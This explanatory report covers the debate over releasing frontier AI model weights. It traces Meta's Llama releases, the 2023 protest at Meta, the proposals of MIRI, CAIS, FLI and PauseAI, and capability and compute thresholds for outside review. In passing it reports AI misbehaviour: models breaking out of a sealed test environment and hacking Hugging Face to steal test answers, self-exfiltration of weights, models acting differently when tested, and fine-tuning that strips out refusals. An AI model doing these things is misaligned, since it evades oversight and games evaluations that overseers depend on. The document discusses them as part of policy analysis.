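# Calls for outside review before frontier AI model weights are released

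## What are model weights, and why did people protest at Meta's offices over them in 2023?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a very long list of numbers called weights. Its developer starts with arbitrary values and has computers adjust them over weeks or months of training on text, until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model and alter it. Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access to the model.

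Since 2023, a number of AI safety advocates have argued that a company should not decide alone whether to release the weights of a "frontier model", one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Some want external review, in which a body the developer does not control assesses the model before its weights are released. Some want a ban on publishing the weights of certain models. Others want companies to stop training more powerful models altogether. A small protest outside Meta's San Francisco office in September 2023 included elements of all three demands, and some of the sharpest criticism of its message came from people who largely shared the protesters' concern.

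### What a download hands over

Most people use a model through its developer's servers. They type into a website or have their software send requests through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another), and they receive only the answers. The developer can monitor what people ask, filter questions and answers, fix a fault for every user at once, and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. Time reported in August 2023 that OpenAI and Anthropic gave businesses and developers only limited, paid access of this kind, and that the companies said this protected against misuse.

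With an open-weight model, the user copies the file to their own machine, and the developer can no longer see how the model is used or switch it off. Some companies release the weights of some models and keep others closed. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that studied open-weight models for President Biden, named Google and Microsoft alongside Meta, Mistral and others as developers that had released weights, but Google keeps its most advanced models closed.

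Much of the appeal of open weights comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model to change how it behaves. MIT Technology Review (2024) described it as the routine way of adapting a pretrained model, and it costs a small fraction of what the original training does. According to New America's *Responsible Use*, Meta gave the prohibitive cost of training for small organisations as one reason for releasing its models, and estimated that training Llama 2 had used about as much electricity as 70 homes do in a year. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the trained model for free and can adapt it cheaply for their own purposes, which is also where the safety worry starts.

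### Why critics thought release was dangerous

Nobody can recall a file once strangers have copied it, as Meta learned early. On 24 February 2023 it released a language model called LLaMA to researchers, whom it approved case by case. About a week later a link to the model appeared on the message board 4chan and spread from there, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Guzman (2023) cited Vice's judgement that this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public, and noted that Meta still meant to continue its open research practices. The leak also showed that releasing a model only to vetted recipients was a fragile compromise.

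In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask about the leak and whether Meta would change how it released models. On 18 July Meta announced Llama 2, free for research and commercial use (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*), and this time it did not vet anyone.

Llama 2 raised a further problem. Developers commonly fine-tune a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the tendency to refuse is stored in the weights, so someone with the weights can train it away. In October 2023, researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, did this cheaply to a large version of Llama 2, which then answered questions about obtaining a dangerous virus. *Public Weights?* (2023), a blog post by one of their colleagues, praised much of the work but found that it had not settled on what it was trying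 to communicate. The experiment showed that the safeguards can be removed, which few dispute, but it did not show how much an attacker would gain from the answers. Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* later put the time needed to remove the guardrails at minutes, and pointed out that the separate "safety layer" Meta advertised was an optional download.

The last part of the worry is that people may draw out abilities that nobody had found when the developer published the model. Code Llama, which Meta released in August 2023, about five weeks after Llama 2, is a mild example. Meta made it by giving Llama 2 extra training on programming. According to Time, the largest versions came close to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on coding benchmarks. Extra training might do the same for something harmful, and anyone could do that training on an open-weight model. An assessment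 at release covers only the abilities that testers know how to bring out at the time. This part of the argument is more speculative than the rest because it extrapolates from a useful product, which Meta made with considerable resources, to outsiders giving a model a dangerous skill.

### The protest of 29 September 2023

Holly Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and had worked at a think tank on wild animal welfare, according to Fortune's (2026) profile of the movement she later joined. She had for years been around effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. She began working on AI only in April 2023, after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

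On 19 September Elmore (2023), in *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to Meta's office at 250 Howard Street at four in the afternoon, ten days later. They could sign up on Facebook, an irony she said she liked. Her post opened with the claim that Meta's frontier models were "fundamentally unsafe", because anyone with the weights could remove the safety measures. It then made three demands of the company:

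- "Stop irreversible proliferation of model weights."
- "Take AI risks seriously."
- "Take responsibility for harms caused by your AIs."

"Proliferation" is a term from nuclear arms control, and "irreversible" refers to the argument about copies. Taken literally, the first demand is for Meta to stop publishing weights. Elmore's statement in the press release, which insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023) reproduced, was slightly different. She said that society should regulate AI the way it regulates pharmaceuticals or airplanes, "so that it is safe before it is released". Regulators of drugs and aircraft do approve products, so this is closer to a demand for outside review than for a ban, although neither the call nor the press release specified who would do the review or what a model would have to pass. Elmore herself wanted to go further, with an indefinite global pause on building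 AI more advanced than what already existed.

By Holly Elmore's count, 25 people came to the protest, though her interviewer in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, recorded some months later, remembered ten. One banner read "Don't open source doomsday", according to DailyAI, which also quoted her as saying that "releasing weights is a dangerous policy" and would become more dangerous as models grew more powerful. She had timed the event to catch employees leaving work and described it beforehand as peaceful and conversational. She later estimated the cash cost at around $2,000, not counting her own salary.

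The protest drew a lot of press attention for its size. IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the engineers' association IEEE, ran a report the following week, and beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI* reproduces its opening. The report described efforts to make AI open source as "a lightning rod" and presented both the protesters' charge and the view that only an open approach can make the technology trustworthy. Elmore told The Inside View that journalists were far more interested than she had expected, almost more than she could handle. She suspected that many of them already had things they wanted to say about Meta and that the protest gave them a story; she did not attribute their interest to the argument about weights. Her next event, an October demonstration aimed at the British government's AI safety summit, drew less coverage than she had hoped, perhaps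 because it was not directed against a company.

Elmore organised the Meta protest herself and later founded PauseAI US, the American organisation she leads. PauseAI, the campaign group that Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023, includes 29 September in a list of past protests, but with the note "not officially PauseAI". It gives 24 January 2024, nearly four months after the protest, as the date PauseAI US registered in California. In the interview, Elmore described the incorporation as still in progress.

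### Meta's side

Before the protest, Meta had argued in the blog post accompanying Llama 2 that openness speeds up innovation and makes models safer, because outside developers can stress-test them and fix the problems they find. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president of AI research, acknowledged in an interview with Time that people could turn the company's models into weapons. She compared this to cybersecurity, where she argued that defenders prevail because there are more of them. Publishing a model, she said, gives an opportunity to "someone in the basement", but also to thousands of people who will improve it. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, called fears of extreme risk "preposterously stupid". Meta also gathered signatures for a statement supporting its approach, including those of the investors Paul Graham and Reid Hoffman (Meta, 2023).

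Pineau's argument depends mainly on this comparison, which is open to challenge. When a defender finds a flaw in ordinary software, the maintainer ships a fix and users install it. But a person who has downloaded a model in order to misuse it has no reason to install a fix. Time noted that AI safety researchers had raised a similar doubt. Disclosure seems to help defenders more than attackers in computer security, they said, but the same may not be true of AI.

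Meta has since come to agree with its critics that some weights should stay unpublished, at least for a time. Under its later Frontier AI Framework, the company would keep a high-risk model internal until it had reduced the danger to moderate levels, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop*. Meta and its critics still disagree about who should decide, since the framework leaves the decision to Meta.

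Meta has been less consistent in what it releases than in what it says. In 2026 it offered a new model, Muse Spark, only through its own servers, as Willison recorded on his weblog. Then in August it published the weights of a smaller family, Muse Glimmer, and said it planned to do the same for Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026). In an essay accompanying the release, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that American open models have to compete with Chinese ones. Platformer observed that the essay's policy proposals "map neatly to Meta's commercial interests". That is a reason for caution about the motive behind the essay, but it does not make the argument wrong.

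### The quarrel over the message

The most popular reply to Elmore's post criticized it. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the existing Llama models were "not dangerous on anywhere near the level" that most people in AI safety worried about, and that he expected them to do significantly more good than harm. He advised her to say clearly that she was protesting a policy because of what future models might do, and to leave out past releases. His comment received 125 votes, compared with 114 for the post.

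Elmore answered that the models were already unsafe because of what people could use them for, and that later releases would be even less safe. Ngo thought this used "unsafe" in two senses. He argued that if campaigners called today's models unsafe and little happened, then in five or ten years every proposal to reduce existential risk would be burdened by alarms that had proved false. Others doubted that a protest needed such care. Tyler Johnston, who had campaigned for animals, said that most of the public would not notice the difference between an unsafe model and an unsafe policy, and that precision matters more in drafting laws. He wanted laws that came close to requiring outside review. They would treat frontier models like nuclear power plants, which no company could deploy without meeting a list of safety criteria.

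Ngo seems to have the stronger argument. His wording doesn't weaken the demand, because the case against a standing policy of release rests on future models. Some later advocates took the same position. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, told the NTIA that current systems probably posed no catastrophic risk and that it wanted to set a good precedent for future ones (MIRI, 2024).

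Elmore also posted the call on a second forum, where a commenter caught a factual problem. She had written as though the danger lay in people removing safety measures. But Meta had released Llama 2 both as a version tuned for conversation, with safety training, and as a "base" model with none, so a user who wanted an unguarded model had nothing to remove. Elmore replied that she had not realised this and would change her wording where she could. Another participant defended her by pointing out that the tuned versions are arguably more dangerous once their safety training is removed, because they are easier to direct towards a goal. The press release includes both points. The correction hardly helps Meta, since the company had still released a model without safeguards.

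A complaint about the words "open source" caused more trouble. The first version of the call accused Meta of free-riding on the goodwill of the open-source community, since Llama had never met that community's standards. The charge had substance, because open-source software comes with code that anyone may study, change and reuse, while Meta kept Llama's training data secret. Columbia Journalism Review also explained that, for Llama 3, a company with more than 700 million users had to ask Meta for a licence, which Meta could refuse. The Open Source Initiative accused the company of "open washing" in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*.

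Meta could resolve this complaint by being more open. Ngo said it was "the exact opposite of the other objections", and Johnston, who had defended Elmore on everything else, agreed with him. Ben West tried to defend the complaint by arguing that if Meta won goodwill by claiming its models were curing cancer, people could fairly object to the claim even if they preferred a policy less likely to cure it. Steven Byrnes replied that if Meta then agreed with the protesters and really started curing cancer, onlookers would be baffled to see them back the next week complaining that this made things worse. West found that persuasive. Elmore called the complaint "maybe too subtle for a protest", added that she was learning, and had removed it by 27 September, two days before the event.

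Something like Byrnes's scenario has since happened. Willison (2026) welcomed Muse Glimmer partly because Meta published it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no clause about large companies. This largely resolves the complaint about the label, but it also puts more copies of the weights in circulation on easier terms.

People also disagreed about whether Meta was the right target. One commenter argued that three other leading companies were racing towards far more powerful systems while talking about safety, whereas Meta dismissed such talk and lagged behind. Another thought that most people see giving a model away as virtuous, so protesting against it would make the firms that kept their models closed look better. Elmore answered that the public already favoured slowing and regulating AI but did not understand what sharing weights involved, so press attention was useful.

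Opposition to open weights attracted at least one person whom a call for a pause would not have. Matthew Barnett said he would attend although he was "vaguely against trying to stop AI development right now". He did not think the Llama models were dangerous yet, but he expected that continued releases would eventually help terrorists, and that a single biological attack would probably cancel out all the good the releases had done. Greg Colbourn, another commenter, took this as a sign that opposing the release of frontier weights could unite a broader coalition.

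Elmore drew the opposite conclusion. In the discussion of the protest, she wrote that irreversible proliferation had been harder to explain than she expected, even to knowledgeable people, because the explanation takes so many steps. A pause would address every kind of harm from AI at once, so people could support it for different reasons, while withholding weights was "more of a one-off issue". One protest of 25 people cannot settle which of them was right about coalitions, but her doubt later received some support from among those worried about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is neutral on open-weight AI and does not favor spending political capital on banning it now. Elmore decided to build her next several events around the pause. She kept the other lesson of Howard Street, that people grasp a complaint more easily when it names a company, and in February 2024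 the protesters went to OpenAI.

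## What do the four advocates ask for, and how do they differ?

Elmore moved closer to the better-known advocates when she shifted her focus from weights to a general pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) have mostly tried to stop or slow the training of more powerful models. The clearest demands about weights come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, and from a 2025 strategy paper whose first author runs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS).

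The three demands take effect at different stages. A halt to training comes first, since a model that is never built has no weights to publish. Review and a ban both let the developer build the model. Reviewers may well approve its release, while under a ban the developer can only use the model or sell access to it. A ban that covers only dangerous models also needs some kind of review to identify them.

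The choice matters a great deal if the harm comes before release. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models, including one it had not yet released, had broken out of a sealed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, to steal the answers to a test, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #78*. For the unreleased model, a review at release would have come too late, and a ban on publishing weights would have made no difference. The newsletter also reported a bill by two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, that would let the government suspend a frontier model's development or internal use as well as its deployment.

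### Yudkowsky and MIRI

In March 2023 FLI asked for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of machine intelligence for more than two decades, replied in Time magazine that six months was far too short. More than 60 years had passed between the first proposals for AI and the systems of 2023, and he thought that making a superhuman system safe could easily take half as long. He also expected the first failure with a superhuman system to kill everyone, so engineers could not learn from their failures as they normally do.

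He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computation allowed in a training run and lower the cap over the years, because better algorithms need less computation to get the same result. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, he wanted the others to be willing to destroy it by airstrike.

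Yudkowsky demanded a halt and proposed no rule on publishing weights. A halt would make such a rule unnecessary for any model above the cap, but his views on releasing smaller or existing models can't be inferred from it. MIRI's documents do address release, but they present the institute's view rather than his.

MIRI gave its view in *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), submitted in March when the NTIA asked for public comment on models with widely available weights. MIRI accepted openness for the models of the day. It noted that outside researchers need access to study how models work and how to make them safer, and called this "an important consideration in favor of current models being made more open". For future models, it wanted a stricter rule that nobody should release weights without being confident that the release would not cause significant harm. Outside evaluators would take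 part in the testing, and the government could block a release that was against the public interest. MIRI argued that developers should not impose extreme risks on people who have not consented to them, and that competition tempts developers to neglect safety.

This demand would let reviewers block a release, which amounts to a ban on releasing any model that fails. MIRI tried to keep some of the benefits of openness by other means. It suggested that the government fund limited access to the internals of powerful models, so that researchers could study them without holding a copy. It also saw promise in research on models that resist fine-tuning for particular tasks. That research might one day make some releases safe, but not releases of models that are already dangerous without fine-tuning.

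Most of the worry about Llama 2 concerned people misusing a model. MIRI also worried about "self-exfiltration", in which an AI system copies its own weights to a place where nobody is monitoring it. Large developers might eventually learn to prevent this, but if the weights of such a system were public, careless people would run it without the same precautions. MIRI thought the models of 2024 probably could not self-exfiltrate, which is consistent with its tolerance for releasing them.

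Malo Bourgon, who heads MIRI, took much the same position before a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he asked whether anyone would want a model to be open source if it could help create an unprecedentedly powerful bioweapon. He also said developers should open-source every model that does not carry such risks.

MIRI's larger proposal is a halt. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and its website has a draft treaty. The notes to If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* advise against merely keeping open the option to shut down AI research later, on the ground that the situation is already out of hand. In November of that year four MIRI researchers set out a fuller plan. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature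 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed a coalition led by the United States and China, with rules that depend on how much computation a training run takes. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic:

- above 10²⁴ FLOP, the coalition would prohibit the run;
- between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the coalition would have to approve and monitor it;
- below 10²² FLOP, developers could go ahead without asking.

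Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, but they want a halt before anyone trains a dangerous system. After that, authorities would have to control who runs the system as well as who trains new ones, and they expect such controls to be more invasive. Open weights would make controlling use even harder, because copies would be on private machines all over the world.

The main text of the proposal has no separate rule for publishing weights, but the agreement would considerably change the supply of open-weight models. By Scher and colleagues' estimates, training the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the computation the agreement would allow, and training OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about five times. Existing copies could stay in use, but nobody could train a new model on that scale, open or closed. The coalition would also require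 anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, to keep it in a monitored facility. A company that wanted to run an open-weight model on a larger cluster of its own would therefore have to accept monitoring and lose some of the independence that attracts people to open weights.

This halt would still include review. The coalition would approve the medium-sized runs, and it would have a technical body with a division that evaluates models, according to MIRI's *Summary*. The restrictions could last for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still conceded, in the version published in conference proceedings in July, that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

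MIRI's 2024 comment to the NTIA answered a government question about weights, while the agreement addresses a different danger, that someone builds a superintelligence at all. MIRI has therefore not exactly reversed itself, but the agreement is far stricter about what people may train, and the 2024 comment omits most of what MIRI now wants.

### The Center for AI Safety

CAIS is best known for its one-sentence statement of 2023, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They judged it "irresponsible" to release the weights of models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. The paper is the most direct treatment of open weights by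 anyone at the head of CAIS, but the three wrote as individuals, so it is good evidence of what Hendrycks thinks and weaker evidence of CAIS's policy.

The three authors acknowledge the clear benefits of open weights, including for safety research, and want developers to weigh risks and benefits before each release instead of committing to openness in advance. Where a model may have catastrophic abilities, they call for thorough testing before release and an independent evaluation of the risk. Their main example is a model with the knowledge of an expert virologist, which might let people without that expertise engineer a dangerous pathogen. So they want some weights to stay unpublished and external review to help identify which. They do not say who would carry out the review or whether the reviewer could overrule a developer, although elsewhere in the paper they favour light legislation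 with mandatory testing.

Much of their reasoning comes from efforts to keep nuclear and chemical materials away from terrorists. A company that sells access to a closed model can let legitimate laboratories use it for the hazardous parts of biology and refuse everyone else, which is impossible once the weights are public. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that secrecy gives governments time to build better defences, though they do not expect it to work forever.

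They also reject a pause. A table in the paper ranks policies by strictness, from open access to weaponizable AI weights, even for rogue states, to "Pause AI". The authors recommend the middle column throughout. They rely on deterrence between the great powers, each of which knows that its rivals could sabotage a reckless project, and they write that their measures "do not halt but stabilize progress". Yudkowsky would presumably find this hopelessly inadequate, since he thinks a superhuman system is deadly whoever builds it.

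CAIS returned to the subject in its newsletter in August 2026, a month after more than 50 companies signed an open letter arguing that open-weight models are essential to American leadership in AI. CAIS replied that developers have very little control over how people use open models, and that attackers generally have the advantage over defenders. If someone released a deadly pathogen, it argued, AI might speed up work on a vaccine, but many people would die before the vaccine was ready. It did not ask for a ban or a review. In the same issue, CAIS took a more definite position on a second open letter, in which employees of AI companies asked the US government to support work on ways to slow AI development deliberately. CAIS wrote that companies and countries need some way to pace themselves together and to verify that the others comply.

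### The Future of Life Institute

FLI, founded in 2014, funds research and advises governments (Bello, 2026, *Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit*). It is best known in this debate for the 2023 pause letter, and it still seems to mainly want a pause. Its July 2026 newsletter, *The most urgent warning shot yet* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), featured a call for the federal government to help bring about "a verifiable pause". In the newsletter, FLI also welcomed the letter from AI company employees as a step in the right direction, but did not mention the companies' letter in favour of open weights, which had come out four days before the employees' letter.

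The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) regulatory proposals come closer to calling for outside review before weights are released, but they do not quite do so. In February 2024, FLI (2024) sent comments to NIST, the US agency for technical standards. One comment addressed the definition of "dual-use foundation models", a US government term for general-purpose models that could also be put to seriously harmful ends. FLI wanted NIST to join parts of the definition with "or" instead of "and", so that more models would count. NIST would then look at more models, but the change would not determine what developers may do with the weights.

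On its policy pages, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls for an international framework to reduce global risks and stop the benefits of AI from concentrating in a few places. Supporters of open weights could endorse the second aim, which is close to their own argument against leaving AI to a handful of companies. FLI also publishes an index in which independent experts grade AI companies on safety. In the summer 2026 edition, Mistral, a French company known for releasing weights, came last, but Meta improved. The newsletter did not link either result to openness.

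None of this directly addresses open weights. FLI wants a pause, which would prevent the release of any models it stopped people from building. We can only guess whether FLI would also want outside review of other models or a ban on publishing some of them.

### PauseAI

PauseAI mainly demands a pause, but its proposal also includes something close to external review. In the October 2024 version, PauseAI (2024) proposed an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. A developer would need the agency's approval before training a model above a certain size, and for the most powerful general models, somebody would have to guarantee their safety first. The developer would need a second approval to deploy the trained model. Independent testers would look for dangerous capabilities, and the agency would allow deployment only if there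 were none.

PauseAI wants deployment to require approval, which is external review with the power to block a release. It did not think this sufficient and warned against relying entirely on evaluations of finished models, which helps explain why it also wants control over training. If the proposal worked as intended, only models that had passed the training check would be reviewed for deployment.

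PauseAI's October 2024 text does not mention open weights. Publishing a model for anyone to download would be deployment in the ordinary sense of the word, which would require the agency's approval, but PauseAI did not spell this out. It did explicitly suggest limiting the publication of algorithms that make training much cheaper, and of improvements that greatly extend what existing models can do. It also wanted developers to be liable for crimes that people commit with their systems. This would probably affect companies that release weights the most, though PauseAI proposed it to make developers more careful in general.

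PauseAI has since replaced this version. In a copy of the proposal dated 4 February 2025, PauseAI (2025) kept the agency and both approvals, and added that treaty talks need the United States and China and should not be open to a veto by any single country. According to a third-party record of a version dated 5 April 2026, PauseAI (2026) now calls the agency the AI Safety Agency. That version also goes well beyond a safety review by letting a large enough coalition of countries veto the deployment of a superhuman system even if it is safe, and object to details such as the values its makers gave it.

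PauseAI's central aim has stayed the same. In September 2025 it announced funding from FLI and repeated that it was working towards a global pause on developing frontier models (PauseAI, 2025). It also removed the word "temporary" from its public statement, because some readers had taken it as a prediction that the pause would be short.

### Are most safety organisations neutral on open weights?

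The companies' letter of July 2026 led some supporters of open weights to suspect that the AI safety movement was leading the other side. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in August that most AI safety organisations had "remained quietly neutral". He knew of none that made opposing open weights central to its activism. A few had proposed policies incompatible with open weights, he wrote, but they treated this as collateral damage. He added that he was not fully up to date and asked readers to tell him of exceptions.

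He is right about what the organisations campaign for. PauseAI and MIRI both mainly demand a halt to training. FLI's July newsletter did not cover the biggest open-weights story of the month. None of the twelve issues of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* from June to late November 2026 has open weights in its title, although the August issue discussed them. The MIRI agreement fits his description of collateral damage almost exactly, because its limits on training apply to open and closed models alike. The 2023 protest at Meta is the nearest thing to a counterexample.

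Some of these advocates have taken a side on releasing weights. MIRI told the US government in 2024 that it should be able to stop some releases. Hendrycks and his co-authors went further. Their main measures for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists included restrictions on open-weight models with advanced virology or cyberattack abilities, with the aim of keeping those weights out of circulation. CAIS's newsletter also took a side in August when it disputed the companies' argument about defence. FLI and PauseAI have said little about releases, but this doesn't make them neutral, and they may just consider training the more urgent problem.

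Some writers focus on open weights without wanting to abolish them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight advanced AI, discusses a possible tiered policy in which governments would encourage openness up to certain capability levels and protect the most advanced models as national security assets. The paper is at most a partial exception to Alexander's observation, because it is research and not an organisation's campaign.

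Alexander's own position was once stricter. In 2016, he was among those who objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open. He explains that they then imagined AI as a set of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone who obtained them to run a frontier laboratory. Frontier AI turned out to need enormous amounts of computation, and he now thinks that people with an open-weight model can use it "but not improve upon it". That claim is too strong, as Code Llama showed. But few people who download a model could afford to train its successor, which may be why many of the advocates who fear superintelligence worry more about the companies that can.

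## How would release be tied to a capability threshold?

Advocates who would withhold only dangerous weights need a way to identify them. Most proposals rely on a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability above which a developer may not publish the weights without approval, or at all. Hendrycks and his co-authors described an informal one, a model with the knowledge of an expert virologist. To turn that into a rule, somebody has to list the abilities, set a level for each, test the model, check the tests and decide whether the weights may be released. Because this is hard, lawmakers have often used a cruder rule based on the amount of computation used in training.

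### From a list of dangers to a decision

People disagree least about which capabilities the threshold should cover. NTIA's 2024 report to President Biden, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, named three abilities a model might have: making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control by deception. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has nearly the same list.

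Setting the threshold is hard because a search engine also gives a would-be poisoner some help. MIRI proposed in 2024 that a developer could be confident in releasing weights once tests had shown that the model does not "meaningfully assist humans with dangerous tasks". This puts the burden of proof on the developer. Testers can measure a model's help by having novices attempt a laboratory task, half with the model and half with only the internet, and comparing how far each group gets. Someone still has to decide how large a difference between the groups counts as meaningful.

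The FRONTIER Act's threshold is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Under the bill, that risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Under MIRI's test, a model that meaningfully helps people make weapons fails, however useful it is otherwise.

Tests have to be harsher for open weights. A company that sells access to a closed model can test the product as customers will use it, with refusals and filters in place. People who download a model's weights can also use any cheap modification that they or others make. NTIA therefore counted a model as dangerous if people could easily modify it to be so, even if the developer had added safeguards. A tester has to remove the refusals, give the model tools such as web search, try different ways of prompting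 it, and fine-tune it on material about the dangerous task. MIRI wanted evaluators to use "all feasible post-training enhancements". What is feasible depends on the attacker the tester has in mind, so setting the test's budget requires a judgement about who might misuse the model.

Outsiders can run their own tests or check the developer's. Checking is cheaper, but it means relying on what the developer chooses to show them. If the developer then decides whether to release the weights, the outsiders can only advise and perhaps embarrass it. A regulator with the power to refuse release would make the threshold binding.

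### Why MIRI doubted its own test

MIRI did not think anyone could yet apply its test to powerful models with confidence. It posed three questions that a developer should be able to answer "with scientific rigor":

- Do the evaluations bring out everything the model can do?
- Do the tasks in the evaluations really measure the dangerous abilities?
- Do those abilities cover all the ways the model could cause unacceptable harm, and might that change?

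The question about elicitation is especially difficult for open weights, because people may find new ways to get more out of a model after its developer can no longer restrict access. MIRI added that a model might notice it is being tested and behave differently. It cited signs of such awareness in Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic had just released.

Testers have to use substitute tasks because no responsible tester will ask volunteers to make a real pathogen. They use written questions about laboratory methods, or practical work with harmless organisms, and must then argue that the results also apply to dangerous ones. A model might answer every written question correctly and still fail to help a beginner complete the practical work. MIRI thought the study of how AI might cause the listed harms was still at a very early stage.

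A test can show that a model is dangerous, but these doubts make it hard to show that one is safe, because a tester who gets no dangerous help may just not have tried hard enough. MIRI said that nobody could yet be confident that a model lacked a particular ability, and that fine-tuning would probably remove any such assurance. Applied strictly, MIRI's standard would keep almost every very capable model closed. The test is easy to apply to weak models, such as those of 2024, and nearly impossible for very strong models to pass, so the difficult cases are the models in between.

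### Counting computation instead

A compute threshold avoids these problems by not measuring ability at all. In its October 2024 proposal, PauseAI counted a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it met any one of three conditions:

- it had more than 10¹² parameters, which are roughly the same thing as weights;
- its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP;
- its developer could expect it to exceed GPT-4's capabilities.

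PauseAI meant these limits to govern training, but several proposals about release use the same kind of line, and the arithmetic is the same.

Developers train language models on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token costs about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the computer works out how to correct the parameters. So

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

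For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is below PauseAI's line of 10²⁵. For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, it gives

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

nearly four times the line, although the model has fewer than half as many parameters as the separate limit of 10¹² allows. These are roughly the dimensions of two models in Meta's Llama 3 family, so the rule would have caught the larger and missed the smaller.

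PauseAI's two numerical limits would also have missed DeepSeek-R1. The model has 671 billion parameters, and Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimate that training it took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both figures are under the limits, yet the model is much better at mathematics and programming than the original GPT-4. PauseAI's third condition would catch it, but only if someone could foresee how capable it would be. MIRI doubted that anyone could, and quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who called predicting a model's capabilities before training a "fun guessing game".

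Capable small models can fall below a computation threshold for several reasons. If better training methods cut the computation needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, a developer could match the 405-billion-parameter model after two years with about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the threshold. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, and the formula counts only the small model's training. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of what PauseAI would allow. Finally, users can have a small model work longer on each problem, and the formula doesn't count computation used after training.

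A compute threshold still has advantages. The developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, an auditor can check the figure against the records, and careless testing cannot lower it. The threshold is a poor way to decide which models are safe, but a reasonable way to choose which ones to examine, as long as someone lowers it when methods improve.

### Who could refuse a release?

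Since 2024, governments, companies and researchers have combined these parts in different ways.

| Design | Trigger | Reviewer | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in training costs | The developer, with a yearly outside audit | The state could sue |
| NTIA plan, 2024 | Signs of dangerous ability, at levels to be set later | Federal government | None yet; restrictions possible later |
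| OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, 2025 | OpenAI's own capability levels | OpenAI, with outside advice on method | OpenAI alone |
| Senate bill S. 2938, 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Energy Department | No deployment without taking part |
| *Beyond the Binary*, 2025 | Demonstrated safety | Safety institutes and other experts | Governments would enforce |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties for bigger companies | Licensed private verifiers, for the biggest | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
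| White House framework, 2026 | A classified level of cyber ability | Federal officials | None |

Of these proposals, SB 1047 came closest to becoming law. The CAIS Action Fund, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, co-sponsored it, which is stronger evidence of interest in controlling releases than the Center's newsletters are. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable mass casualties or comparable harm. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, without needing an official's approval before release.

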